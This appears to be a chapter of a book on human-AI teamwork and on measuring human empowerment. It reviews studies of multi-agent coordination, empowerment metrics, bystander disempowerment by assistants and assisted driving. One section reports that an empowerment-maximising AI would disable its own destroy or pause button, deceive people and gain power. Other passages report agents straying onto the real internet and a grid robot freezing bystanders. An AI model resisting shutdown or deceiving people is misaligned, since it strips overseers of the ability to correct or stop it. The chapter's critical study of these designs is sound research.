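In the table of 100 patients, adding a second copy of the triage system would leave the best possible total at 95, since identical copies make identical mistakes. A different system would raise that total to 98 if it was right about three of the five patients whom both the nurse and the first system misjudged, though the nurse would still need to know when to believe it. Consistent with this, Zöller and colleagues (2025), cited in the chapter, found that groups combining human and AI diagnoses did better than either alone when their errors differed.

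Buying from another supplier may not be enough to avoid a mistake, because different language models often make the same one. AI can also make the people in a group more alike. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites evidence that people who write with language models express themselves more uniformly, so ten AI-assisted opinions may contain fewer distinct views than ten unaided ones.

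However, in a study of repeated creative work by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), AI-only groups began with more varied output than mixed groups of people and AI but lost that variety over successive rounds. Mixed groups eventually produced more varied work, apparently because people kept adding new material while the AI preserved what was already there. The diversity researchers find in a mixed group may therefore depend on when they measure it.

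### The cost of passing work along

Even when members have different strengths, coordinating them can take more effort than their contributions are worth. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, studies AI agents that divide a job among planners, solvers and reviewers, as an organisation's staff would. Human colleagues can often fill gaps in a message from shared history or by asking around, but AI agents must rely on what is in their prompts, files and shared memory. Liu calls the burden of keeping this information usable as it moves "contextual transaction cost". It includes handoffs, details lost in summaries, gradual changes of meaning and checking.

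On this account, adding an agent or a stage of work pays only if

extra gains from specialisation, parallel search, diversity and checking > extra costs of passing context, computing and governance risk

Suppose an AI agent writes 100 discharge plans and makes a mistake in ten. The hospital adds a second agent, which fixes six of them. But the second agent sees only a summary of each patient's record, so it may make a correct plan faulty when the summary leaves something out. If it does this to three plans, the number of faulty plans falls from ten to seven. If it does this to eight, the number rises to twelve, and adding the second agent has made patients less safe.

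Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation. Groups organised like human committees, hierarchies or assembly lines were less efficient than a single agent, and committees were the least efficient. Groups that kept their evidence in a shared memory or changed their structure to suit the task did better than a single agent. Liu wrote the rules for which tasks would create gains and losses, so the results mainly show what the theory implies.

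The runs with real language models are a better test, and their results were less favourable to groups. There were 12 completed runs for each form of organisation, using commercial models on tasks such as software repair and legal review.

| Form of organisation | Quality | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 100% | 81.4 |
| Assembly line | 89.0 | 83% | 39.9 |
| Shared memory | 94.1 | 100% | 45.1 |
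| Structure chosen for each task | 92.6 | 100% | 53.6 |

The shared memory improved quality by two points and almost halved efficiency. But efficiency here depends on a choice of Liu's:

efficiency = quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

The number λ sets how heavily costs count. If λ were zero, the shared memory would rank first. A hospital might accept a high cost for slightly safer discharge plans but not for slightly better menus, so the ranking can't be the same for every job.

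Weaker models had more to gain from checking. In eight runs per form with open-source models, the assembly line raised quality from 68.6 to 76.2. With so few runs, and with models that were already small by 2026 standards, these results illustrate Liu's argument but don't settle it. None of the runs tested what happens when a person has to use the result. Liu argues that someone should decide in advance which evidence and doubts must reach that person along with the answer. Otherwise, the nurse might receive a confidently worded discharge plan after a summary left out the first agent's warning about the patient's kidneys.

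### What the scores leave out

A nurse who gets 91 of 100 patients right may understand where the triage system tends to fail, or she may be following a warning light that comes on when the system is unsure, without knowing what the light means. Her score doesn't show which, and few performance studies measure the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 estimates don't cover longer-term outcomes such as learning or the loss of skill.

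The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closer than most to measuring participants' influence. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues think reflects the dominant partner's views. Pairs with AI produced a more even spread, so AI may have stopped one partner from dominating the other. But the researchers inferred this from the finished proposals, and the same spread would appear if the AI had drawn both partners towards its own suggestions, reducing the influence of each.

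They also measured how much AI-written text survived. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the sentences the AI gave them, while some kept none. This doesn't directly measure influence either, because a person may have shaped the sentences through many instructions before keeping them all, or may have taken the AI's central idea without keeping any of its sentences.

A third measure was how well participants judged their own ideas. They had to choose one of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random choice would give 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may flatter people's early ideas, or that people absorb an idea less deeply when AI helped to produce it. Participants with AI were also less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, although their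 proposals were better. Yet they reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety than people working alone without it, so their mood would have been a poor indicator of how well they could judge their own work.

The experiment could not measure choice, because it randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. A few other studies examine aspects of participants' agency. The remote-driving experiment tracked how drivers treated each other after researchers switched off the aids, and the learning experiments described earlier tested people without AI after they had practised with it. McKee and colleagues (2024), cited in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, let people decide whether to keep working with an artificial partner. Their decisions depended partly on how warm and competent the partner seemed, after accounting for how well it had performed.

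## Measuring what each participant can still bring about

Records of people's actions don't show what else they could have done. If the nurse sends every patient home this week, the discharge figures will be the same whether she had several alternatives each time or none. To measure her choice and influence, an observer has to count the outcomes she can bring about, including the ones she doesn't choose.

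### Control as a channel

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to do this that comes from the theory of communication. Engineers rate a telephone line by how much information it can carry from one end to the other. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the message going in, and what its sensors register some steps later as the message coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, in bits:

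empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's sequence of actions, and S is its later sensor reading. I is their mutual information, the average amount S reveals about A. "Max" means the agent picks its actions in whatever proportions make I largest.

Suppose the patient in bed six waits in a room with four doors. If all four are locked, he will still be in the room a minute later whatever he tries, so his empowerment is 0 bits. If they are unlocked and each opens onto a different place, where he ends up shows which door he chose, and the four distinguishable results give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four opened onto the same stretch of corridor, his empowerment would again be 0. Unreliable doors also reduce empowerment. With two doors that each lead to the other's destination 10% of the time, he has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

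Klyubin and colleagues deliberately measured an agent's control through its own senses. A neurosurgeon might notice that a man can make a particular neuron fire, but if the man never perceives the result, this ability adds nothing to his empowerment. Similarly, the nurse's notes might change how the triage system ranks patients on another floor, but the measure would exclude this influence if no effect of it ever reached her. The measure also includes control that is no use to anyone, such as an animal's ability to make a flash in the dark that only it can see.

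### Having options and using them

Capacity depends on what would happen after each action, even if the agent rarely takes it. "Effective" empowerment is the information that actions carry about their outcomes, given how the agent actually behaves. If the patient in the second room takes the garden door nine days out of ten and the day-room door on the tenth, his choices carry 0.47 bits. If he always goes to the garden, they carry none, even though all four doors still open. A low figure can therefore mean that someone has lost options or only that he prefers one of them.

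Capacity is the better guide to how much choice a participant has. But an observer can estimate effective empowerment from records of behaviour, without knowing what untried actions would lead to. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* for AI agents that browse websites, use software tools and play text games.

Simple counting fails with text because two differently worded sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to score how well a later observation fits the current situation, once with the agent's action and once without it. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action mattered. In two games simple enough for the true values to be calculated, the estimates followed them closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

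The researchers hypothesized that effective empowerment tracks general ability, and it often did. On three of four kinds of simulated website, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment in a grid game from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

The exceptions are more useful for judging what the measure captures. On shopping sites the relationship disappeared, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. On a copy of Reddit, one model scored surprisingly well partly because in 40% of its runs it ended up on the real internet, where it reached many places unrelated to its task. In a retail customer-service test that every model mostly failed, the smaller models scored highest on the measure because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

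The estimator did pick out one important kind of action, gaining access, without being designed to detect it. When agents had to find a login before they could work, typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. (True mutual information is never negative, but the approximation can be.) A hospital could watch for similar jumps when an AI agent gains access to more of the hospital's systems. The tests used models of GPT-4o's generation, so the scores are out of date. Song and colleagues also measured only AI agents, not what the people working with them could still bring about.

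### From futures to goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) count attainable goals instead of distinguishable results, because an agent can control some results, such as error messages, that hardly anyone wants. They want an AI system to use this count as its objective, so that it acts to preserve and increase human power.

A goal here is any set of situations in which a person would have what she wanted, such as "the patient is home by Friday". The AI system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, but it never guesses which goal a person has.

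The measure starts with C, a person's chance of attaining one goal from the present situation:

- C = 1 if the goal already holds
- C = 0 if events have ended without it
- C = γ × (the average C at the next step) otherwise

The number γ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts slightly less the longer it takes to reach. The axioms for C require, among other things, that it depend only on what would probably happen and that better prospects always raise it. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest.

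Individual power then combines the chances for all of a person's possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. The table uses ζ = 2 and, for simplicity, ignores delays and any goals that already hold.

| The patient's position | Σ C² | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach any of four destinations for sure | 4 | 2 bits |
| Can reach either of two destinations for sure | 2 | 1 bit |
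| Has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four he chooses | 1 | 0 bits |
| Ends up at one of four at random, whatever he does | ¼ | −2 bits |

Several axioms determine this formula. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing, and one goal's effect on the ranking of situations must not depend on the chances of the others. Together, these two axioms lead to a sum over goals. If delaying every goal equally must never reverse a ranking, each chance C must enter the sum as C^ζ. Shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise power, so ζ must exceed 1.

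The measure uses a logarithm so that its values for unconnected parts of life add up. If the patient can choose any of four destinations and, separately, either of two dinners, he can attain eight combinations. That gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the destination and 1 bit for the dinner.

None of these axioms requires ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prefer it partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A patient who fully controls which of four outcomes occurs scores 2 bits, and one whose outcome depends entirely on luck scores −2.

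### Adding up people and moments

A ward has many people on it, so the next step combines their individual powers into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, P is about −0.09, although the total is the same.

One of the axioms is anonymity, as in the voting theorem, so P is the same whether the nurse or the doctor has the 4 bits. Another requires that adding a person of unlimited power leave P unchanged, which prevents some people's great power from making up for others' powerlessness. A third requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up with more power than the stronger one.

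Heitzig and Potham derive a kind of minimum right from the formula. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, nothing the system gives one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. But the protection weakens in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum in the formula is 1.5. Reducing one of them to 0 and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. A smaller sum means a higher P, so a system following the formula would accept that trade. A higher ξ extends the protection. With ξ = 2, for example, gains to three other people can't make up for taking one person's last bit. But for any fixed ξ, gains to a large enough group can outweigh that loss.

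Long-term power, L, then extends the calculation over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is aggregate power t steps from now, γᵣ discounts later steps, and E averages over the possible futures in the system's model. The parameter η (eta) penalises swings in power over time, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1, two time steps and no discounting, power of 1 at both steps gives L = 0, while power of 2 followed by 0 gives −0.32. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or reward such swings, so Heitzig and Potham's choice rests on a value judgment that a system should keep people's power steady.

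The AI system finally chooses among its actions with probabilities that depend on the long-term power to follow:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the long-term power that the system expects after action a, again with a penalty for uncertainty. With β = 5, the system is 32 times as likely to take an action as one worth one bit less. A higher β would bring it closer to always taking the top-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham advise against always taking that action, because the system's model will contain errors and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A system that maximized the score might badly damage whatever the score left out.

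### How such a system would behave

One prediction from small worked models is that the system would limit how many options it offers. Klyubin and colleagues' measure always rises with the number of distinct options, but people make more mistakes when they choose from long lists. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the option she wants with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β now measures her accuracy. The best menu then has about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options, which is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2.

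| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

So a nurse with twenty treatment plans on her screen would have hardly more power than a nurse with two. She might not agree, because with the six-option menu she also ends up with the wrong plan 40% of the time.

The system would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose the doctor has two possible orders and gives or confirms the wrong one 10% of the time. If the system obeys at once, her chance of getting what she wanted, after a small discount for delay, is 0.891. If it asks once, this rises to 0.964, because she can catch a mistake and start again. A second question lowers it to 0.958, because correct orders fail more often and the process takes longer.

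It would also make binding commitments. A delivery robot might have two unlabelled buttons, one that sends it for medicines and one that sends it for blankets. A nurse who has to guess has a 50% chance of getting whichever one she needs, which with ζ = 2 gives her −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and is bound to follow the labels, she has 1 bit, because she can now plan around what the robot will do, even though it can do no more than before.

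The 2026 paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes one small grid simulation with a robot, a person and a locked door that the person can't open. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and treated every open square of the grid as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world with one person. Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper with tests and with methods that work at larger scale, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

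### Refusing shutdown, and other troubling results

The same mathematics predicts behaviour that many people would find alarming. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button adds to a person's power because she can decide whether the system runs. But if she presses it, she loses the system's help, temporarily with the pause button and permanently with the destroy button. For most settings of the model, the system leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

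The system may disable even the pause button. In one numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if it estimates that the chance of her pressing it is less than about 1 in 11. Otherwise it disables both buttons. A system is less likely to let anyone stop it if it estimates that its help is more useful.

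A system might also mislead people about one another. Suppose the nurses on two wards exaggerate their patients' urgency because each thinks the other does, and each would report honestly if she believed the other did. If the system told each nurse that the other was honest, it would be lying, but the beds would go to the right patients and more people could attain their goals.

A third possibility is that the system gains more power than it gives. If it does research for the hospital and shares everything it finds, some of the findings may make sense only to the system. The formula for L has no term for the system's own power, so a widening gap between its power and people's does not count against the system unless people lose power as a result.

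Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase human power as L measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. On the growing gap, they add that it is debatable whether a power-seeking system is a problem if people gain power too. For deception, they suggest penalizing any difference between what people believe about one another and what the system's model predicts. This would discourage lying, but a large enough gain in power could still outweigh the penalty.

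The general reply is least convincing for shutdown. People have most reason to destroy a system when they suspect that its world model is wrong, and the system would use that same model to decide whether to let them. In a seminar abstract with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig makes the related concession that a system that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power.

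### Power that depends on the system

A person can also score well but be helpless if the system fails. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small probability that it will stop working, act at random or even act to reduce human power.

How much this helps depends on the assumed chance of failure. Suppose one design of the triage system gives the nurse 3 bits while it works but lets her own skills fade, so that she has 0 bits if it fails. Another design trains her as they work and gives her 2 bits either way. If the assumed chance of failure is 5%, the first design scores 2.57 and the second scores 2, so the system would let her skills fade. At 20%, the first scores only 1.74, so the system would train her. The two designs score the same at a failure rate of one in seven, which is far higher than most hospitals would accept from their software. To protect the nurse's skills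 in this case, the hospital would have to set the assumed failure rate far above the real one.

### Serving every goal or guessing one

In a better-known approach, the AI system works out what a person wants and helps her get it. In an "assistance game", the system starts out unsure of her utility function and learns about it by interacting with her. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes she has a single true utility function and that her behaviour reveals it. They argue that people's goals change and that the same behaviour can fit several goals.

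But a system that tries to serve every goal can serve a person's actual goal less well. Suppose the triage system can spend an hour either making it certain that the patient can go home, which would rule out a rehabilitation unit or a hospice, or giving him a 60% chance of whichever of the three he prefers. The second plan gives him slightly more individual power, 0.11 bits against 0, so the system would tend to choose it even if he had been asking to go home all week. A system that guessed his goal would do better for him on average if its guess was right more than 60% of the time, but a wrong guess would leave him no chance of getting what he wanted.

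Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which the system weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and keeps revising the weights. With 80% of the weight on home and 10% on each alternative, the first plan scores 0.8 before taking the logarithm and the second scores 0.36, so the patient would probably get his wish. This gives up some of the original appeal because the system again relies on its beliefs about what he wants.

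Even without weights, somebody has to list the possible goals, and the list affects the score. A patient who can choose with certainty between going home and going to a rehabilitation unit scores 1 bit. If the list splits "home" into "home by taxi" and "home by ambulance", and he can have either, he scores 1.58 bits, though nothing on the ward has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest deriving the goals from the states in the system's world model. The score would then depend on how finely the model divides up the world, so a hospital could raise its scores by using a finer division.

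### Options people don't understand, and power they share

Misunderstanding lowers individual power only when it stops people from attaining their goals. If the nurse doesn't know she can override the triage system, an accurate model of her behaviour will show that she doesn't, and her score will fall. But if she can get any result she wants by following prompts she doesn't understand, her score is as high as that of a colleague who could explain every step. Her score would also stay the same if she had absorbed the triage system's priorities, because the formula weights every possible goal equally, whether or not she still cares about it.

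The channel measure has a different gap because it takes its maximum over every sequence of actions, including ones she would never think of. For example, it fully counts an override hidden six menus deep, as long as she would notice its effect.

Both measures are also calculated for one person at a time, so they can miss power that people hold together. Suppose a patients' council of 101 members decides by majority whether to keep the ward's discharge rule. Acting together, the members can be certain of keeping or changing it, which is worth 1 bit. In Heitzig and Potham's calculation, however, each member faces 100 others who might want either result. Whichever way she votes, her side wins about 54% of the time, which gives her −0.78 bits. If the hospital abolished the council and tossed a coin instead, she would have −1 bit. By this formula, each member would lose only about a fifth of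 a bit, even though the patients together would have lost control of the rule.

Voting-power indices, which count how often a single vote decides the result, also assess members one by one. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power by which shared goals its members could attain together, and build the aggregate from that. They do not develop the idea, which would be a substantial addition because a council of 101 people contains more than 10³⁰ possible groups.

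## How help for one participant can take power from another

One person's empowerment score can rise because someone else's has fallen. Suppose the ward's delivery robot works for the nurse and parks a linen trolley in the corridor outside bed six, where she can reach it from either side. The patient, who is practising walking, could previously get to the day room, the garden, the bathroom and the nurses' desk. With the trolley in his way he can get to only two of these four places, so his empowerment has dropped from 2 bits to 1. The nurse's score includes the benefit to her but not the patient's loss.

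Although the patient is a participant in the ward, he is a bystander to the robot because it serves the nurse. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call a loss like his "bystander disempowerment". It can happen without anyone intending it. The robot's objective never included the patient's options, so the robot may be doing exactly what its makers trained it to do.

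### Worse off than with which assistant?

To say that the robot has cost the patient something, an observer needs an alternative to compare it with. Yang and colleagues put two assistants in turn into the same surroundings, with the same user and the same bystander. One is the trained assistant and the other is a "reference" assistant. At each moment they estimate the bystander's effective empowerment, and they add up these figures over the whole episode, counting later moments slightly less. Then

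disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to that reference.

This can detect losses that older measures of AI side effects miss. Suppose a porter wheels the patient to the day room at ten and the garden at three, whatever the patient does. The patient still gets to both places, so a measure that counts reachable situations shows no loss. But his actions no longer affect where he ends up.

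### When small trades add up to a loss

Some of an assistant's actions help everyone, such as clearing a fallen box from the corridor. Others raise the user's expected empowerment from that moment on and lower the bystander's, both compared with the reference. Yang and colleagues call these "local tradeoff actions", and parking the trolley is one. A few of them need not leave the patient worse off overall, since the robot may also hold doors open for him. Their theorem gives a condition under which the losses win:

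disempowerment ≥ ηδ − ε

Here η (eta) is how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant would in the same situations, δ (delta) is the least the bystander loses from each one, and ε (epsilon) is the most he could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants.

Suppose the robot comes down the corridor 20 times in a shift. The trained robot blocks the patient's way on 70% of these trips, and the reference robot would block it on 20%. Ignoring the discount for later moments, η is 20 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 10. If he loses at least 0.3 bits from each blockage, he loses at least 3 bits over the shift. If the open doors are worth at most 2 bits to him, his net loss is at least 1 bit. If the trained robot blocked him on only 45% of trips, η would be 5 and he would lose at least 1.5 bits from the blockages. The open doors could be worth more than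 that, so these bounds wouldn't show whether he lost or gained overall.

δ includes effects on later moments, so if three blockages all deprive the patient of the same later chance to reach the garden, the multiplication counts that chance three times. The formula is valid only when the losses are separate. It also leaves out the user's gain, but that gain explains why an assistant trained to help the user would keep choosing such actions.

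### Four hundred small grids

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on five-by-five grids. Each contains two simulated people (a user and a bystander), an assistant, walls and boxes. The people take the shortest route to their goals, and a new goal appears elsewhere whenever one of them arrives. Boxes can block their way, and only the assistant can move the boxes. A program generated the layouts and boxed the user in at the start of each, so that the assistant had something to help with.

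The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability, and trained assistants with two objectives on each layout. One objective was to maximise the user's empowerment. The other, goal inference, was to work out what the user was trying to reach and help her reach it. They compared both with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment, empowerment maximisation | Layouts with disempowerment, goal inference |
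|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range from 27% to 96% is less alarming than it looks, because the definition counts any fall, however small. If trained and random assistants were equally good for bystanders, chance differences would produce a fall in about half of the layouts, so rates between 40% and 60% are weak evidence that training generally made things worse for bystanders. Where the rate was about 30%, most bystanders did at least as well with the trained assistant as with the random one.

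The last row is much stronger evidence. The layouts and the assistant's abilities were the same for both objectives, so the objective must account for the gap between 27% and 96%. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on one inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing him. An assistant that maximises empowerment calculates the user's future options on the assumption that the bystander moves at random. Because this calculation already allows for his movements, the assistant has less reason to stop them. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

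More capable assistants were sometimes better for bystanders. With empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move boxes from anywhere, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user and could more often pick a harmless one.

### Blocking, narrowing, trapping and freezing

Yang and colleagues also watched sample runs from the layouts where bystanders lost most, and saw a different cause at each level of capability.

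An assistant that could push but not pull pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. This happened with empowerment maximisation but not with goal inference, so neither objective was safer in every case.

When the assistant could also pull boxes, it took some from the sides of the grid, built a narrow passage with them and stood in it until the user came that way. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the assistant did not do this reliably.

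In the third case, the bystander began the episode trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no incentive to free the bystander.

In the fourth, the assistant froze the bystander whenever he tried to move while the user was nearby.

Whether the trained assistant harmed the trapped bystander depends on the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so he was worse off with the trained assistant than with a random one, but no worse off than with no assistant at all. A random baseline can also make the trained assistant look better than it is, because a random assistant pushes boxes into people's way. A hospital that compared its new robot with one moving at random could approve a robot that left patients worse off than no robot would.

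Another weakness is how the researchers estimated empowerment. They tried each possible first move for a person, let everyone, including the assistant, act at random until the third step, and recorded where that person ended up. The formal definition, however, uses the assistant's real behaviour. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and itself, but not what it would do next. A robot that always steps aside for patients would get the same score as one that never does if both were standing in the same doorway.

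The simulated bystanders also never adapted. A real patient might learn the robot's timetable and walk between deliveries, or he might give up walking, so the grid simulations can't show whether his loss would shrink or grow.

### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this "joint empowerment" on 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these (96%). The rate for that objective never exceeded 56% in the main test, so the layout matters a great deal as well as the objective.

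The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, while the user reached significantly fewer. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only some of the help.

The robot's objective could also weight the two people unequally. Suppose the robot can follow a plan that gives the nurse 3 bits and the patient 0.5, or one that gives her 2.2 and him 1. With equal weights the totals are 3.5 and 3.2, so the robot chooses the first plan, which gives the patient half as many bits as the second. It would choose the second plan only if its objective weighted his bits more than 1.6 times as heavily as hers.

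Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, so somebody has to decide. A supplier that sells assistants to users has a commercial reason to give bystanders little weight, since they aren't its customers. On the ward, the hospital answers to both the nurse and the patient and could decide how much weight each gets. It is less clear who could decide this on a pavement shared by several firms' delivery robots.

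Simply adding up gains and losses can give odd results when there are many bystanders. If ten patients would each lose 0.1 bits, their combined loss would outweigh a gain of 0.8 bits for the nurse, so her robot might hardly help her in a busy corridor. The robot would also accept a plan in which one patient lost 1.5 bits and twenty visitors gained 0.1 bits each. An aggregate that penalises inequality would make such trades harder to justify.

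The assistant would also need to know what each person is able to do. A gap that doesn't limit a visitor on foot may leave a wheelchair user with no options. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could realistically know this about every bystander.

### Drivers who stopped taking turns

Real people do adapt to one another's assistants, and a driving experiment shows one way they may do it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people in the United States and paired them for ten rounds of driving. Each person drove a palm-sized robot car over the internet, watching through its camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut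 a car's speed by 75%, and drivers who crashed earned nothing for that round.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver gets 10 points for a clear run and loses 4 by swerving. If both drivers swerve, each gets 6. If they take turns swerving, each averages 8. Now suppose both cars have a system that swerves automatically at the last moment, which loses the driver only 3 points. A driver who goes straight then gets 10 if the other swerves by hand and 7 if not, while a driver who swerves by hand gets 6 either way. Neither driver has a reason to swerve by hand in any single round, although taking turns would still earn them both more over time.

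The researchers gave both drivers in each pair the same assistance. Some pairs had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, both systems or neither. Half the pairs in each group could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!".

| Assistance | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
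|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Steering assistance also reduced one-sided concessions, from 34.6% of rounds to 4.7% among pairs without messages, while braking assistance raised them to 48.6%. The braking system gave each driver time to see what the other was doing. Drivers with the steering system sped up, and by the time one of them gave way, it was often too late for the other to benefit.

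Money doesn't fully explain the drivers' behavior. When cars had both systems, the researchers made the automatic swerve more costly than a manual one, so that taking turns paid best. Drivers who could send messages still took turns far less often than those with no assistance. Shirado and colleagues suggest that steering assistance made people stop seeing the road as a shared problem or, in the terms of team reasoning, stop asking "What should we do?"

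Among pairs with messages, drivers with steering assistance averaged $0.65 a round, against $0.56 without it, and they crashed less. But they lost a way of influencing each other. A driver who gives way can expect something back only if the other driver is paying attention to her, and few drivers paid attention to each other when the steering system was on.

In a further test with 60 people, the researchers switched the steering system on or off after the fifth round and told the drivers. When it was switched on, concessions soon fell. When it was switched off, concessions did not significantly recover in the last five rounds. The evidence for this lack of recovery comes from 15 pairs and a few minutes of driving. These pairs had also never driven without the system before, so they may have never formed a habit of taking turns, rather than lost one.

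*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up with the same main result. It compared real and virtual cars with 240 people, and no pair with steering assistance took turns in either setting. One assisted driver wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while an unassisted one wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." The follow-up is not an independent replication because it comes from the same group. Its figures for real cars are also so close to the earlier ones that some sessions may be the same, so the clearest new evidence comes from the virtual cars.

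In both driving studies, the two drivers always had the same help, so neither study has a bystander in the strict sense. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) comes closer to having one. In that online experiment with 3,552 people, only one player in each pair had an AI system that could decide for her, and the outcome affected both players. People made choices that lowered welfare.

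### Designing assistants for shared spaces

The hospital would first have to choose a comparison for the ward's robot that matters to patients, such as a human porter or a corridor with no robot. It could then measure where patients, including those who use wheelchairs or walking frames, can go on ordinary days, as well as how fast the nurse gets her supplies.

Much of the harm in the grids came from ordinary details, such as where the robot waits when it has nothing to do and whether it can undo what it has just done. An assistant that can push a trolley into a doorway but not pull it out again should probably not push it there. It is harder to say whether an assistant owes a small favour to someone it doesn't serve, such as moving one box for the trapped bystander when that would have barely inconvenienced the user.

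Designers need to decide separately whether to give a robot power over other people. A robot that can hold a lift or lock a door has a power similar to the freeze button, and the grid results suggest that whether it misuses this power can depend on an objective that looks harmless. If the robot can do its job without the power, withholding it is safer than relying on the objective to prevent misuse.

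The driving experiments also raise the question of what kind of help a robot should give. A robot could stop when it meets a patient and let him and the nurse sort out who goes first, or it could steer round him at speed. Steering round him is quicker and may be just as safe, but it removes an occasion for people to deal with each other. That hardly matters on an empty night shift, but it might matter on a ward where patients and staff depend on small courtesies.

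Personal software agents raise the same problems. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. Suppose an office has twelve rooms and each manager's assistant holds one spare. One such assistant leaves eleven rooms for everyone else, but ten leave only two. A developer who tested one assistant on its own would miss the problem, because eleven rooms would still be free. Better reasoning may not lead the assistants to share. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, cooperated less in economic games than models without that step, and that groups of reasoning models earned less together. Newer models may behave differently.

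## Keeping participants' understanding

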